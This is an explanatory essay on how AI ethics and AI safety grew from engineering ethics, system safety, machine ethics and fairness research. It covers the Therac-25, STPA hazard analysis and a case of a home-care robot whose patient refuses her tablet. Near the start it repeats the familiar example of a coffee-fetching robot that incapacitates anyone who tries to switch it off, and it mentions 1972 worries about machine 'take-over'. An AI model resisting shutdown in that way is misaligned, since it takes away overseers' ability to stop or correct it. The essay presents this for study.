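# The disciplines behind AI ethics and AI safety research, and how the community divided

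## What the communities are and how they got their names

Researchers in the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence (AI) study how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Two communities do much of this work. People in AI ethics work mainly on injustice, accountability and other harms of AI systems already in use, and their main conferences are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). People in AI safety work mainly on AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. Since 2023, some members of the two communities have quarrelled in public over which harms deserve attention. Both communities drew people and ideas from older fields, whose definitions of machine failure differ.

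### What each field counts as a failure

Engineering ethics is the study and teaching of engineers' duties to the public, clients and employers. Wallach describes engineering ethicists as people who apply ethical principles to engineering and teach engineers to notice the moral problems in their own work. The description appears in *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, a report on workshops that the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, began in 2015. In this field, failure is the fault of a person or a profession, because an engineer knew of a danger, or should have known, and did nothing.

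System safety is the engineering discipline of finding and controlling hazards that arise from a whole system, including its operators and the organisation that runs it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) quotes the definition of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline: "the management of hazards: their identification, evaluation, elimination, and control". In the discipline's vocabulary, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sets out, a loss is an outcome that people have defined in advance as unacceptable, an accident is an event that causes a loss, and a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. The loss counts as the failure even if every component met its specification. Accidents can happen in that case because the danger lies in how components, operators and managers interact. Safety is therefore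 an "emergent" property, one that exists only at the level of the whole system, as *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains. The neighbouring discipline of resilience engineering studies how people and machines together adapt to surprises and recover from failures. Its practitioners count a surprise against a system when nobody could absorb or repair it.

Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning. Philosophers in the field ask whether a machine could be ethical, and according to which moral theory, while engineers try to build such a machine. Researchers consider it a failure when the machine makes a morally wrong choice or when its program cannot represent the morally relevant features of the situation.

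Value alignment is the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values, and also the research programme that pursues this aim. Different people started it than started machine ethics, and for a different reason, though the two sound alike. In Wallach's account, leaders of AI research proposed value alignment to keep future superintelligent machines safe, more than a decade after work on machine ethics began. The typical failure is a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal. Francis Rhys Ward, then about to start a doctorate on AI, repeats a well-known example in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will incapacitate anyone who tries to stop it, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

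The AI safety community includes the people who work on value alignment and many who work on more ordinary technical faults. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the community usually attributes failures to a mis-specified objective function, meaning that the formula the system maximises leaves out something its makers cared about.

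In fairness research, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists study discrimination, accountability and transparency in automated decisions. Peter Asaro, who teaches media studies at The New School, describes a typical failure in an essay excerpted by Public Seminar. A program learns from past salaries what to offer a new employee, and it offers women less than men because employers used to. AI ethics is the wider community around this research. According to Roytburg and Miller, its members trace failure to sociotechnical systems that encode old inequities and spread them at scale. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work. Members also ask whose values an objective represents, which specifying the objective correctly does not answer.

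People using these definitions can judge the same system differently. If the salary program does exactly what its makers asked, a fairness researcher still sees a clear failure, but there may be none under a strict definition of AI safety, which concerns behaviour nobody intended. Similarly, a diagnostic model can pass every accuracy test and still be part of a hospital that a system-safety engineer considers hazardous.

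### The shifting meaning of "AI safety"

Ward begins his essay by observing that two research communities both said they were working on "AI safety". He had worked in one of them, a community of safety engineers, at a programme in York for assuring autonomous systems. These engineers set safety requirements for a particular machine, then collect evidence from tests, formal verification and expert judgement that it meets them. He called the other community "longtermist", meaning that its members give great weight to the far future. They wanted to know how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He wrote for researchers in either community who wanted some insight into the other.

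*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* is an account from inside the second community by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute. In this account, people worried about human extinction adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject respectable, and stretched it to cover problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The broader meaning caught on, and a fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher without claiming to work on extinction. Some people then took up "AI existential safety" to recover the old meaning, and others moved to "AI alignment". More recently, a researcher talking to the writer claimed, roughly, to do only alignment and none of that crazy safety stuff. The writer thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

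One participant's memory is weak evidence about why other people chose a word, but the sequence fits the documents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early technical agenda, defined its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of real-world AI systems, a definition that does not mention extinction.

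*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 papers, shows how widely the peer-reviewed work ranged. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning models that make mistakes on messy or unusual data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older technological safety. The breadth they found is partly a result of their method. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in many people who would never have described themselves as members of an AI safety community, and they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of AGI takes place.

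Their conclusion is compatible with the complaint from Kroll and colleagues that AI safety researchers ignore safety science, although the two seem to conflict. Making a classifier robust to noise improves the reliability of one component, and the objection from system safety is that a reliable component does not make a safe system. Dobbe makes the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, to which 96 experts contributed. By then "AI safety" had become an umbrella term. The report covers bias, privacy, labour markets and copyright as well as loss of control, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites it as an example of "safety" being used for the whole effort to manage risks from advanced AI. What the term should cover is still in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it should cover all research that aims to reduce harm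 from AI.

### The shifting meaning of "AI ethics"

"AI ethics" changed in a different direction. Its early questions were about the machine as a moral being. *A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and proposed a theory and practice of "machine ethics". *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) reports that a 2005 symposium on the subject brought computer scientists and philosophers together. As late as 2012, *The Machine Question*, a symposium with "AI, Ethics and Moral Responsibility" in its subtitle, asked whether a machine could be a moral agent and what moral claims it might have on people.

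Asaro dates a separate line of work to the 2010s. It concerned how automated decisions affect the poor and groups that already suffer discrimination, and he suggests calling it "data justice" or "algorithmic justice". Meanwhile, companies published more than a hundred sets of principles under the name "AI ethics" within a few years. Asaro regards these largely as a way to avoid regulation, and he doubts that AI ethics is a coherent field. *Machine Ethics: the design and governance of ethical AI and autonomous systems* describes the building of moral machines as the smaller branch of AI ethics and the ethical application of AI as the larger one.

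Borenstein, Grodzinsky and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics*, counted the Google Scholar titles that combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "ethics" or "ethical". They found 81 from 1985 to 2015, including one in 1985 and 10 in 2015, then 128 in 2018 and 334 in 2019. Most papers that use the name were published after its meaning had changed. The search misses papers on "machine ethics" or "algorithmic fairness" whose titles lack the other search words, so the counts reflect the spread of the name more closely than the growth of the field. In *The ethics of AI and the moral responsibility of philosophers*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, an organiser recalls that a 2016 seminar on the subject drew a modest turnout, and that a comparable event eighteen months later had standing room only.

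### Chronology

| Year | Name |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Norbert Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* |
| 1956 | Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence |
| 1984 | Charles Perrow, *Normal Accidents* |
| 1987 | Waldrop, "machine ethics" |
| 2005 | Symposium on machine ethics, Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) |
| 2009 | AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures |
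| 2011 | Nancy Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World* |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico meeting, Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2018 | First conferences in the FAccT and AIES series |
| 2023 | Open letter on pausing AI training, Future of Life Institute |
| 2025 | First International AI Safety Report |
| 2026 | Kroll and colleagues, *Unsafe at any AUC* |

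### Whether one community split

People who write about this history often call it a fragmentation or a schism; Roytburg and Miller use both words. In July 2023 the linguist Emily Bender objected to the word "schism" after two journalists asked her about the apparent schism between people who fear that an all-powerful AI will go rogue and people who study the harms of automation now. In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Bender (2023) replied that the question assumed a false history. In the passage that OODA Loop reprinted, she points out that a schism happens to something that "once was a whole and now is broken apart". Using the word therefore implies that AI safety and AI ethics were once a single thing.

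Historical records could settle whether one community divided. If it did, the two kinds of researcher should have written papers together and cited each other before the split, and done so less afterward. They should also have shared a society, a conference or a funder, and some people should remember leaving it. If several communities never joined, these links should be rare from the earliest years, and the researchers should not have known each other when somebody first brought them together. The history could also be mixed, with many small fields gathering into two large ones that never became one.

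Roytburg and Miller's data cannot show which of these histories is correct. The papers they studied date from 2020 to 2025, long after both communities had formed, and a gap in 2020 would look the same whether or not the communities had once been connected. Their background section is evidence against their choice of word, because it gives the two communities separate origins. It traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects), and AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology.

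The Hastings workshops provide better evidence. Wallach reports that the experts who attended knew the people in their own field, but at first neither knew those working on similar problems in other fields nor understood their research. Wallach and his co-chairs had won the grant for the workshops by arguing that the fields were isolated, so they had some reason to find isolation. Still, it is hard to see why former colleagues would have needed introductions. Similarly, according to the insider's history of "AI safety", people at the time grouped AI ethics with self-driving-car safety as "short-term safety", although the two fields were almost entirely separate.

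Wallach's report, however, describes "AI safety and ethics" as one young field with a small cadre of engineers and social scientists, and *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) calls the two communities "overlapping". Perhaps a partial union formed after 2015 and broke up by 2023. Testing that would take co-authorship and attendance records from those years. Bender seems to be right about the longer history, and "separation" is a safer word than "schism" because it makes no claim about whether the communities were once united.

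### The case of the refused medicine

An invented case makes it easier to compare what researchers in each field would look for. A home-care robot brings a patient her medicine, and she refuses it.

A 79-year-old woman lives alone, and her doctor has prescribed one heart tablet each morning. A care agency leases a robot from its maker to bring her the tablet and a glass of water, ask her to take the tablet, and record whether she did. The maker trained the software on the records of earlier patients and judges each new version by the share of prescribed doses that patients take. This morning she refuses the tablet without giving a reason. She may dislike the side effects, she may have mistaken the day, or the pharmacy may have sent the wrong tablet and only she has noticed. Every part of the robot is working as the maker specified, and it can accept her answer, ask again in an hour, try to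 persuade her, or send a message to the agency's nurse, her doctor or her daughter.

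## Engineering ethics and computer ethics

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the robot comes to believe that its software will keep pressing patients until they take tablets they have good reason to refuse. Her manager disagrees and wants to ship it. Engineering societies have fairly definite guidance on what she should do next, which they wrote with bridges and buildings in mind.

### What an engineer owes the public

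The first duty in the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers also owe loyalty and confidentiality to clients and employers, so several rules deal with conflicts between these duties. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and life or property is in danger, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that fall below engineering standards, she must refuse to sign them, tell the authorities and withdraw from the project. She must also report colleagues who break the code. NSPE adopted the code in 1964 and has revised it many times.

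Other engineering societies' codes are similar. NSPE surveyed them and found that all but a handful address disclosing concerns to authorities, but only about half mention discrimination or harassment. An engineer who learned ethics from these codes would quickly notice a physical danger but might take longer to recognize an unfair salary offer.

The rules get much of their force from licensing. US states license engineers, and a licensed engineer takes "responsible charge" of the work she certifies. North Carolina's transport department, NCDOT (2026), teaches that this requires direct control of the work, full professional knowledge of it, the authority to reject it, and the ability to answer questions about it. The state's licensing board can restrict what a disciplined engineer may work on, or order her to take more training or retake the exam.

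Engineers also learn the code through cases. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on the conduct of an anonymous "Engineer A". In one case, Engineer A used AI drafting tools to produce design documents and reviewed the design only at a high level. According to NSPE, the board welcomes new technology as long as the engineering remains professional.

### Early warnings about computers

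Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), acted on the duty to refuse before any computing code of ethics mentioned it. In 1947 he published a letter in *The Atlantic* refusing to share his wartime work with an aircraft company researcher who wanted it for guided missiles. His 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in once it has started, so they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Value alignment researchers later took up the same problem.

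In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss what their work might do to society. Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Its organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, first planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time the group met, the title had lost its reference to responsibility and become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research".

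John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said it was "too early to speculate", but Michie handed out a questionnaire asking when machines would match adult intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether the risk of an eventual "take-over" was significant. The dangers the group listed in 1972 included loss of control over systems too complex to understand, automated city networks that disregard human values, and surveillance and persuasion in the service of tyranny. Today the first two would fall under AI safety research and the third under AI ethics research. At the end, the participants signed a statement that the social consequences were increasingly important and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, but they did not commit themselves to further work.

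Powell considers the claim that it was too early disingenuous. McCarthy readily forecast that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies, which is also speculation. Michie had to consider his funding, because a government review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to recommend moving money away from research like his. Michie's plans of April 1971 covered only threats, but the report written after the meeting gave benefits roughly equal space. The timing suggests that funding may have played a part, though Powell leaves open the extent to which money or sincere belief influenced each participant. The archives do show that these researchers saw specific risks and put off acting on them. Michie tried to arrange another meeting for 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he couldn't find enough money and participants.

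In one of the papers Michie had circulated, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to relying on the computer scientist to protect everyone else from computers. His objection also applies to engineering ethics, which relies on engineers in much the same way. Weizenbaum went further in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He mocked his colleagues as an "artificial intelligentsia" and argued that people should not hand certain tasks to computers, such as those of a judge or a psychotherapist, however well the computers perform them. Michie accused him of "demagogy" and replied that reason and the technological extension of human powers are, on balance, forces for good.

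### Computer ethics becomes a subject

In the essay excerpted by Public Seminar, Asaro traces software ethics directly to engineering ethics. Much of software ethics concerned "safety-critical" programs, such as those that control aircraft or nuclear plants, and the warning against entrusting lives to unstable or imprecise software.

In the early 1980s, computer scientists in Palo Alto, California, founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility because they were alarmed by the part computers might play in a nuclear war. The group campaigned against President Reagan's proposed missile shield. It named an award after Wiener and gave it first to David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a government panel on the shield because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. The second award went to Weizenbaum.

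Two philosophers published founding texts in 1985. James Moor's essay *What Is Computer Ethics?* argued that people can shape computers to do almost any task they can describe logically, and so keep arriving at situations for which no policy exists. They often have to clear up a conceptual confusion, such as what sort of property a program is, before they can write one. *Computer Ethics*, a textbook by Deborah Johnson, who later took part in the Hastings workshops, treated the problems largely as new versions of old moral ones. If Johnson is right, a code of ethics for computing can adopt the duties of the older professions with some adjustment, but on Moor's view a conscientious programmer may face cases that no existing rule covers.

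The professional societies adopted the older duties almost word for word. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which also writes technical standards, uses the same words as NSPE to ask its members to put the public's safety, health and welfare first, as Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) notes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) bases its code on the understanding that "the public good is always the primary consideration" and addresses it to everyone who uses computing in a way that affects others, including students. ACM (2018) described the current version as the first update since 1992.

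### Why the means worked less well for software

ACM addresses its code to everyone in computing, but its complaints procedure covers only its own members. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, told Xconomy that the association had disciplined or expelled some people under the 1992 code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". Expulsion is also a mild penalty, because someone expelled from ACM or IEEE can carry on working. As Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, most countries don't require a licence to write software for a living.

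Engineers tried to change this. Texas became the first US state to license software engineers, in 1998, and NSPE and three other bodies then developed a national licensing exam, first held in 2013 (NSPE 2018). Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) ended it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight partly blames the requirement that candidates first pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers had never studied. A different syllabus might have attracted more of them, but it seems unlikely to have attracted very many while employers could hire programmers without a licence.

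Finding the responsible person is harder still. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, analysed the difficulty in 1996 as the problem of "many hands", a phrase that the political scientist Dennis Thompson had applied to public officials in 1980. She returned to it with three colleagues in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. On the account of blame she uses, a person is to blame for a harm if she caused it and her action was faulty. Software makes the cause hard to trace at four levels:

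- No single person in a company makes all the decisions about a product.
- Different teams write different parts of it, and often bring in code from outside.
- The finished program depends on other programs.
- The hardware may be at fault, or the connection between hardware and software.

Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Programmers call errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards, which hides whether anyone acted badly. People blame the computer, which she compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies claim ownership of a product in their terms of service while disclaiming liability for it.

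Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes these barriers higher. One group chooses the data, another picks the type of model, a third trains it and a fourth monitors it in use. Many teams also start from a model that another company has already trained, which itself involved many people. Fault is also harder to establish. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any single wrong diagnosis as one of the errors they predicted, and if accuracy drops once doctors start using it, they can call that a bug.

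It is still possible to assign responsibility. According to a 2017 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, inquiries, inquests and tribunals in many countries have long divided responsibility for accidents among the many parties involved, at least for legal purposes. Cooper and colleagues themselves regard tracing the source of a harm as a solvable technical problem. Many people work on a bridge too, but responsible charge settles in advance who answers for it, because one named engineer must take responsibility for the whole design and know enough about it to do so. Most software teams don't have to appoint such a person, and a team building on another company's model might struggle to find anyone who could honestly take the job.

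### Could principles do for AI what they did for medicine?

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers noticed that many of these sets of principles resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European Commission's expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Doctors had made such general principles part of their training and hospital policy, so it was reasonable to hope AI developers could do the same.

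Mittelstadt gives four reasons to doubt that ethical principles will work as well in AI development as in medicine. First, doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. A company's developers work for its shareholders, and the people their system affects may want something different. Second, medicine has a long record of failures from which it drew specific rules. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and US research rules followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable history. Third, hospital ethics committees and review boards decide what a word like "fairness" requires in a particular case. Developers mostly have to interpret the word themselves, so two of them can sincerely endorse it and build incompatible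 systems. Fourth, a negligent doctor can lose her licence or face a malpractice suit, while AI developers generally face no comparable penalties.

The evidence on codes suggests that the last difference matters a great deal. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer who wrote, after the ACM revised its code, that he now knew what to tell his boss if asked "to do something like that again". But a study that Mittelstadt cites found that the ACM code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A broader meta-analysis of professional codes, which he also cites, found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built it into their culture and enforced it.

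Defenders of principles accept that a principle rarely settles a case, but they value its effect on professional culture. Repeating "do no harm" to medical students, for example, shapes what they notice and what their colleagues will tolerate. A doctor who believes in patients' autonomy makes sure that a patient understands her treatment instead of just getting the form signed. On this view, AI principles could slowly change what developers expect of each other, which would make laws work better. The meta-analysis gives this view some support, since culture was part of what made codes effective, but it doesn't support publishing principles and doing nothing more.

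Another response is to start from cases. Prindle Institute's *High Theory and Ethical AI* cites the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's observation that people often agree about what to do while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Mittelstadt would welcome more case studies, particularly of systems that companies sell. He also proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police facial recognition, and extending ethical scrutiny from individual developers to the businesses that employ them. NSPE's discussions of Engineer A show how cases can build up a profession's judgement, though its board writes for people who already hold licences they could lose.

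AI ethics thus took over from these older fields the written code, the list of principles and the ideal of the professional who speaks up, but not the licence, the disciplinary board or the engineer's signature. Developers who act on conscience sometimes have an effect without these, and Mittelstadt finds some cause for hope in the protests of Google employees against their company's military and censorship projects. But he adds that developers who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences, and that the public shouldn't have to depend on their willingness to accept them.

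### What an engineering ethicist would ask about the robot

An engineering ethicist would first ask who approved the robot for use in patients' homes, and whether that person understood the whole system, including any model the maker bought from another company. The maker measures success by the share of doses taken, so a version that talks people out of sensible refusals will look like an improvement. The ethicist would then ask whether anyone on the team noticed this and, if so, whom they told and what happened next.

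Under the NSPE code, the patient's safety comes before the care agency's wishes, even though the agency, not the patient, is the maker's client. An engineer whose manager dismissed the problem would have to report it to the maker or the agency and, if patients were in danger, to an appropriate outside authority. If the agency insisted on a design below engineering standards, the engineer would have to leave the project. The ethicist would also want to know whether the maker had told the agency's nurses that the robot may respond in the same way to a patient who has spotted the wrong tablet and one who has mistaken the day. Weizenbaum would probably have asked whether any machine should be persuading a sick woman to take medicine.

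## System safety and resilience engineering

An engineering ethicist investigating an accident looks for the person who knew of the danger and kept quiet, while a system-safety engineer accepts that there may be no such person, and perhaps no broken part either. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to start by assuming that the people running a system acted in good faith on the information they had. If an accident can happen without bad faith or a broken part, reliable components and conscientious staff aren't enough to show that a system is safe.

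### Accidents without a broken part

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives Leveson's first lesson as the principle that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A train that halts whenever a signal lamp fails is unreliable, but its passengers are safe. The opposite case is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that a jolt from the unfolding legs set off the touchdown sensors. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors behaved as engineers expected, and the software met its written requirements, which didn't mention the jolt.

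In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain which systems are prone to accidents in which small faults combine. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It has tight coupling if each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time or slack to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom hurt anyone. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough to understand. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine and spread before the operators work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

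Perrow was pessimistic about remedies, because extra safety devices add complexity. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, but operators of a tightly coupled one have to follow procedures exactly, and it is hard to do both in the same plant. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Kroll and colleagues draw on Perrow but think people too readily describe disasters as unforeseeable. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger from its rubber seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that they had come to accept the warning signs as routine, which she called the "normalization of deviance". The remedy for a disaster nobody could have foreseen is to simplify the technology or abandon it, but if somebody did foresee it, the organisation needs to get better at listening.

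### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard account in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, so the main danger was the strong beam firing with no target in the way. Physical interlocks prevented this on the earlier Therac-20. AECL left them off the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines.

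In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software missed the correction because she made it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed a dose reading far too low and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't usefully explain. Operators often saw error messages and were used to pressing "P" to proceed. She pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

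AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the fault, the hospital put the machine back into use, and three weeks later it overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised the keystrokes until they could produce the error at will. AECL corrected it, but a different programming error caused another overdose in Yakima, Washington, the following January.

The Therac-25 had defective components, so it isn't a pure case of an accident without a broken part. But the Therac-20 had the same editing error, where it only blew fuses. The error became deadly on the Therac-25 because of the missing interlocks, the cryptic messages, and a manufacturer, AECL, that had left software errors out of its safety analysis. After an earlier overdose in Ontario, AECL had blamed a switch, modified it, and claimed that the machine was at least five orders of magnitude safer. An investigator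 looking for a single root cause would have stopped at the first bug, and fixing it would not have prevented the death in Yakima, which involved a different bug.

Boeing made a similar inference, according to Kroll and colleagues. It argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. Nobody explained important differences in the new aircraft to the pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

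### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their attention flags within about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators have to use them when something unusual has gone wrong. The most successful automatic systems rarely need a person to take over, so they may need the most expensive operator training.

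The driver who died in Florida in May 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot was supposed to monitor the system and take over when necessary. Tesla first said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a truck against a bright sky. US accident investigators found that the system couldn't identify a truck crossing its path, and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* uses the crash to argue that telling people to stay alert is a weak safeguard, and that the car itself has to make inattention difficult.

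Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who began working together in the early 1980s, argued more generally for treating the operator and the machine as one unit, a "joint cognitive system", and asking how well the pair keeps control of a situation. A diagnostic program that is more accurate than the doctor using it can still make the pair perform worse if the doctor can't tell when to overrule it.

Resilience engineering grew out of this work in the 2000s. Hollnagel lists four abilities an organisation needs: responding to trouble, monitoring what is going on, learning from experience and anticipating what may come. Woods studies brittleness, the tendency of a system to perform well within its design limits and collapse just outside them. People usually prevent the collapse by improvising. For example, a human carer bringing the patient's heart tablet would probably notice if it was a different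 colour from yesterday's, even if checking the colour wasn't one of her listed duties. If the robot replaces her, that check is lost even though nobody decided to remove it.

Hollnagel later argued that investigators should study ordinary days, when work goes right, at least as closely as accidents. Leveson, who had helped edit the first book on resilience engineering in 2006, replied that he was attacking a kind of safety engineering that hardly anyone practises. Both want to design safety into systems beforehand, but Leveson puts more trust in constraints that engineers work out in advance, while Hollnagel puts more in people's capacity to adjust.

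### Leveson's model of accidents

Leveson's model is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An older style of investigation traces a chain of events back to a cause. In STAMP, an accident happens because the controls on a system failed to keep it within safe limits. A controller may be a program, a nurse, a company or a regulator. According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, it needs four things:

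- a goal, including the safety constraints it must enforce
- some way of acting on the process it controls
- feedback about the state of that process
- a model of how the process works.

Accidents often happen because the controller's model no longer matches reality. The Therac-25 operator, for example, believed the machine had delivered too little radiation.

Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not represent what a false accusation does to a family. Dobbe argues that including those consequences in the model would have led officials to constraints against unjustified accusations. The need for such constraints is easier to see in hindsight, so the approach should be judged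 by whether it identifies them beforehand.

### A hazard analysis of the home-care robot

Leveson's method for anticipating hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) divides it into four steps, which analysts repeat as a design changes.

The analyst first lists the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. For the robot, these might be that the patient is harmed by taking or missing a medicine, and that someone overrides her decision about her own body. The analyst then lists the hazards, such as the robot pressing her to take a tablet that nobody has checked, or the patient missing doses without any clinician knowing. Finally, the analyst rewrites each hazard as a constraint, such as "the robot must not press her to take an unchecked tablet".

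Next the analyst draws the control structure. The doctor controls the prescription, and the pharmacy controls what is in the packet. The maker controls the robot's software, and the agency sets the robot's instructions and the nurse's workload. The robot asks questions, persuades and sends messages. Feedback comes from the patient's answers, the dose record and the maker's statistics. Even a rough drawing would show that nothing the patient says reaches the pharmacy.

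In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for two of the robot's actions.

| | Robot asks again or persuades | Robot messages the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Action missing | She has mistaken the day and misses a dose she needs | Nobody learns that the tablet is wrong |
| Action given | She takes a wrong tablet under pressure | Trivial messages teach the nurse to ignore them |
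| Wrong time or order | Persuasion starts before anyone has checked the tablet | The message arrives after she has given in |
| Too long or too short | The robot keeps on until she gives in | The robot gives up after one unanswered message |

Finally, the analyst works out causal scenarios, the ways each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the robot records a dose only as "taken" or "not taken". The record then omits the reasons for refusals, so each new version gets better at overcoming sensible refusals too. In another scenario, the robot does send a message, but it is the nurse's fortieth that shift and reads only "dose refused".

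These scenarios lead to requirements. The robot should ask for a reason and pass on her words, and it shouldn't ask again until someone has checked the tablet. The maker should stop counting every refusal as a failure. The agency needs enough nurses to read the messages, a requirement that nobody would find by testing the robot alone.

An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), would find different problems. The analyst lists each function, imagines how it could fail, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to set priorities. This works well for a gripper that drops the glass, but it would miss a robot delivering the wrong tablet if every function on the list worked correctly.

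STPA can also go wrong at the start. If the maker and the agency list the losses without asking patients, they may not count overriding her decision as a loss, and every later step will miss it.

### Safety cases

Once engineers have controlled the hazards as well as they can, someone has to decide whether the system is safe enough. In many British industries, the operator must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram that breaks a top claim into smaller claims and links those to test results or other evidence. For the robot, the top claim might be that it can safely bring tablets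 to patients who live alone, provided a nurse is on duty to answer its messages.

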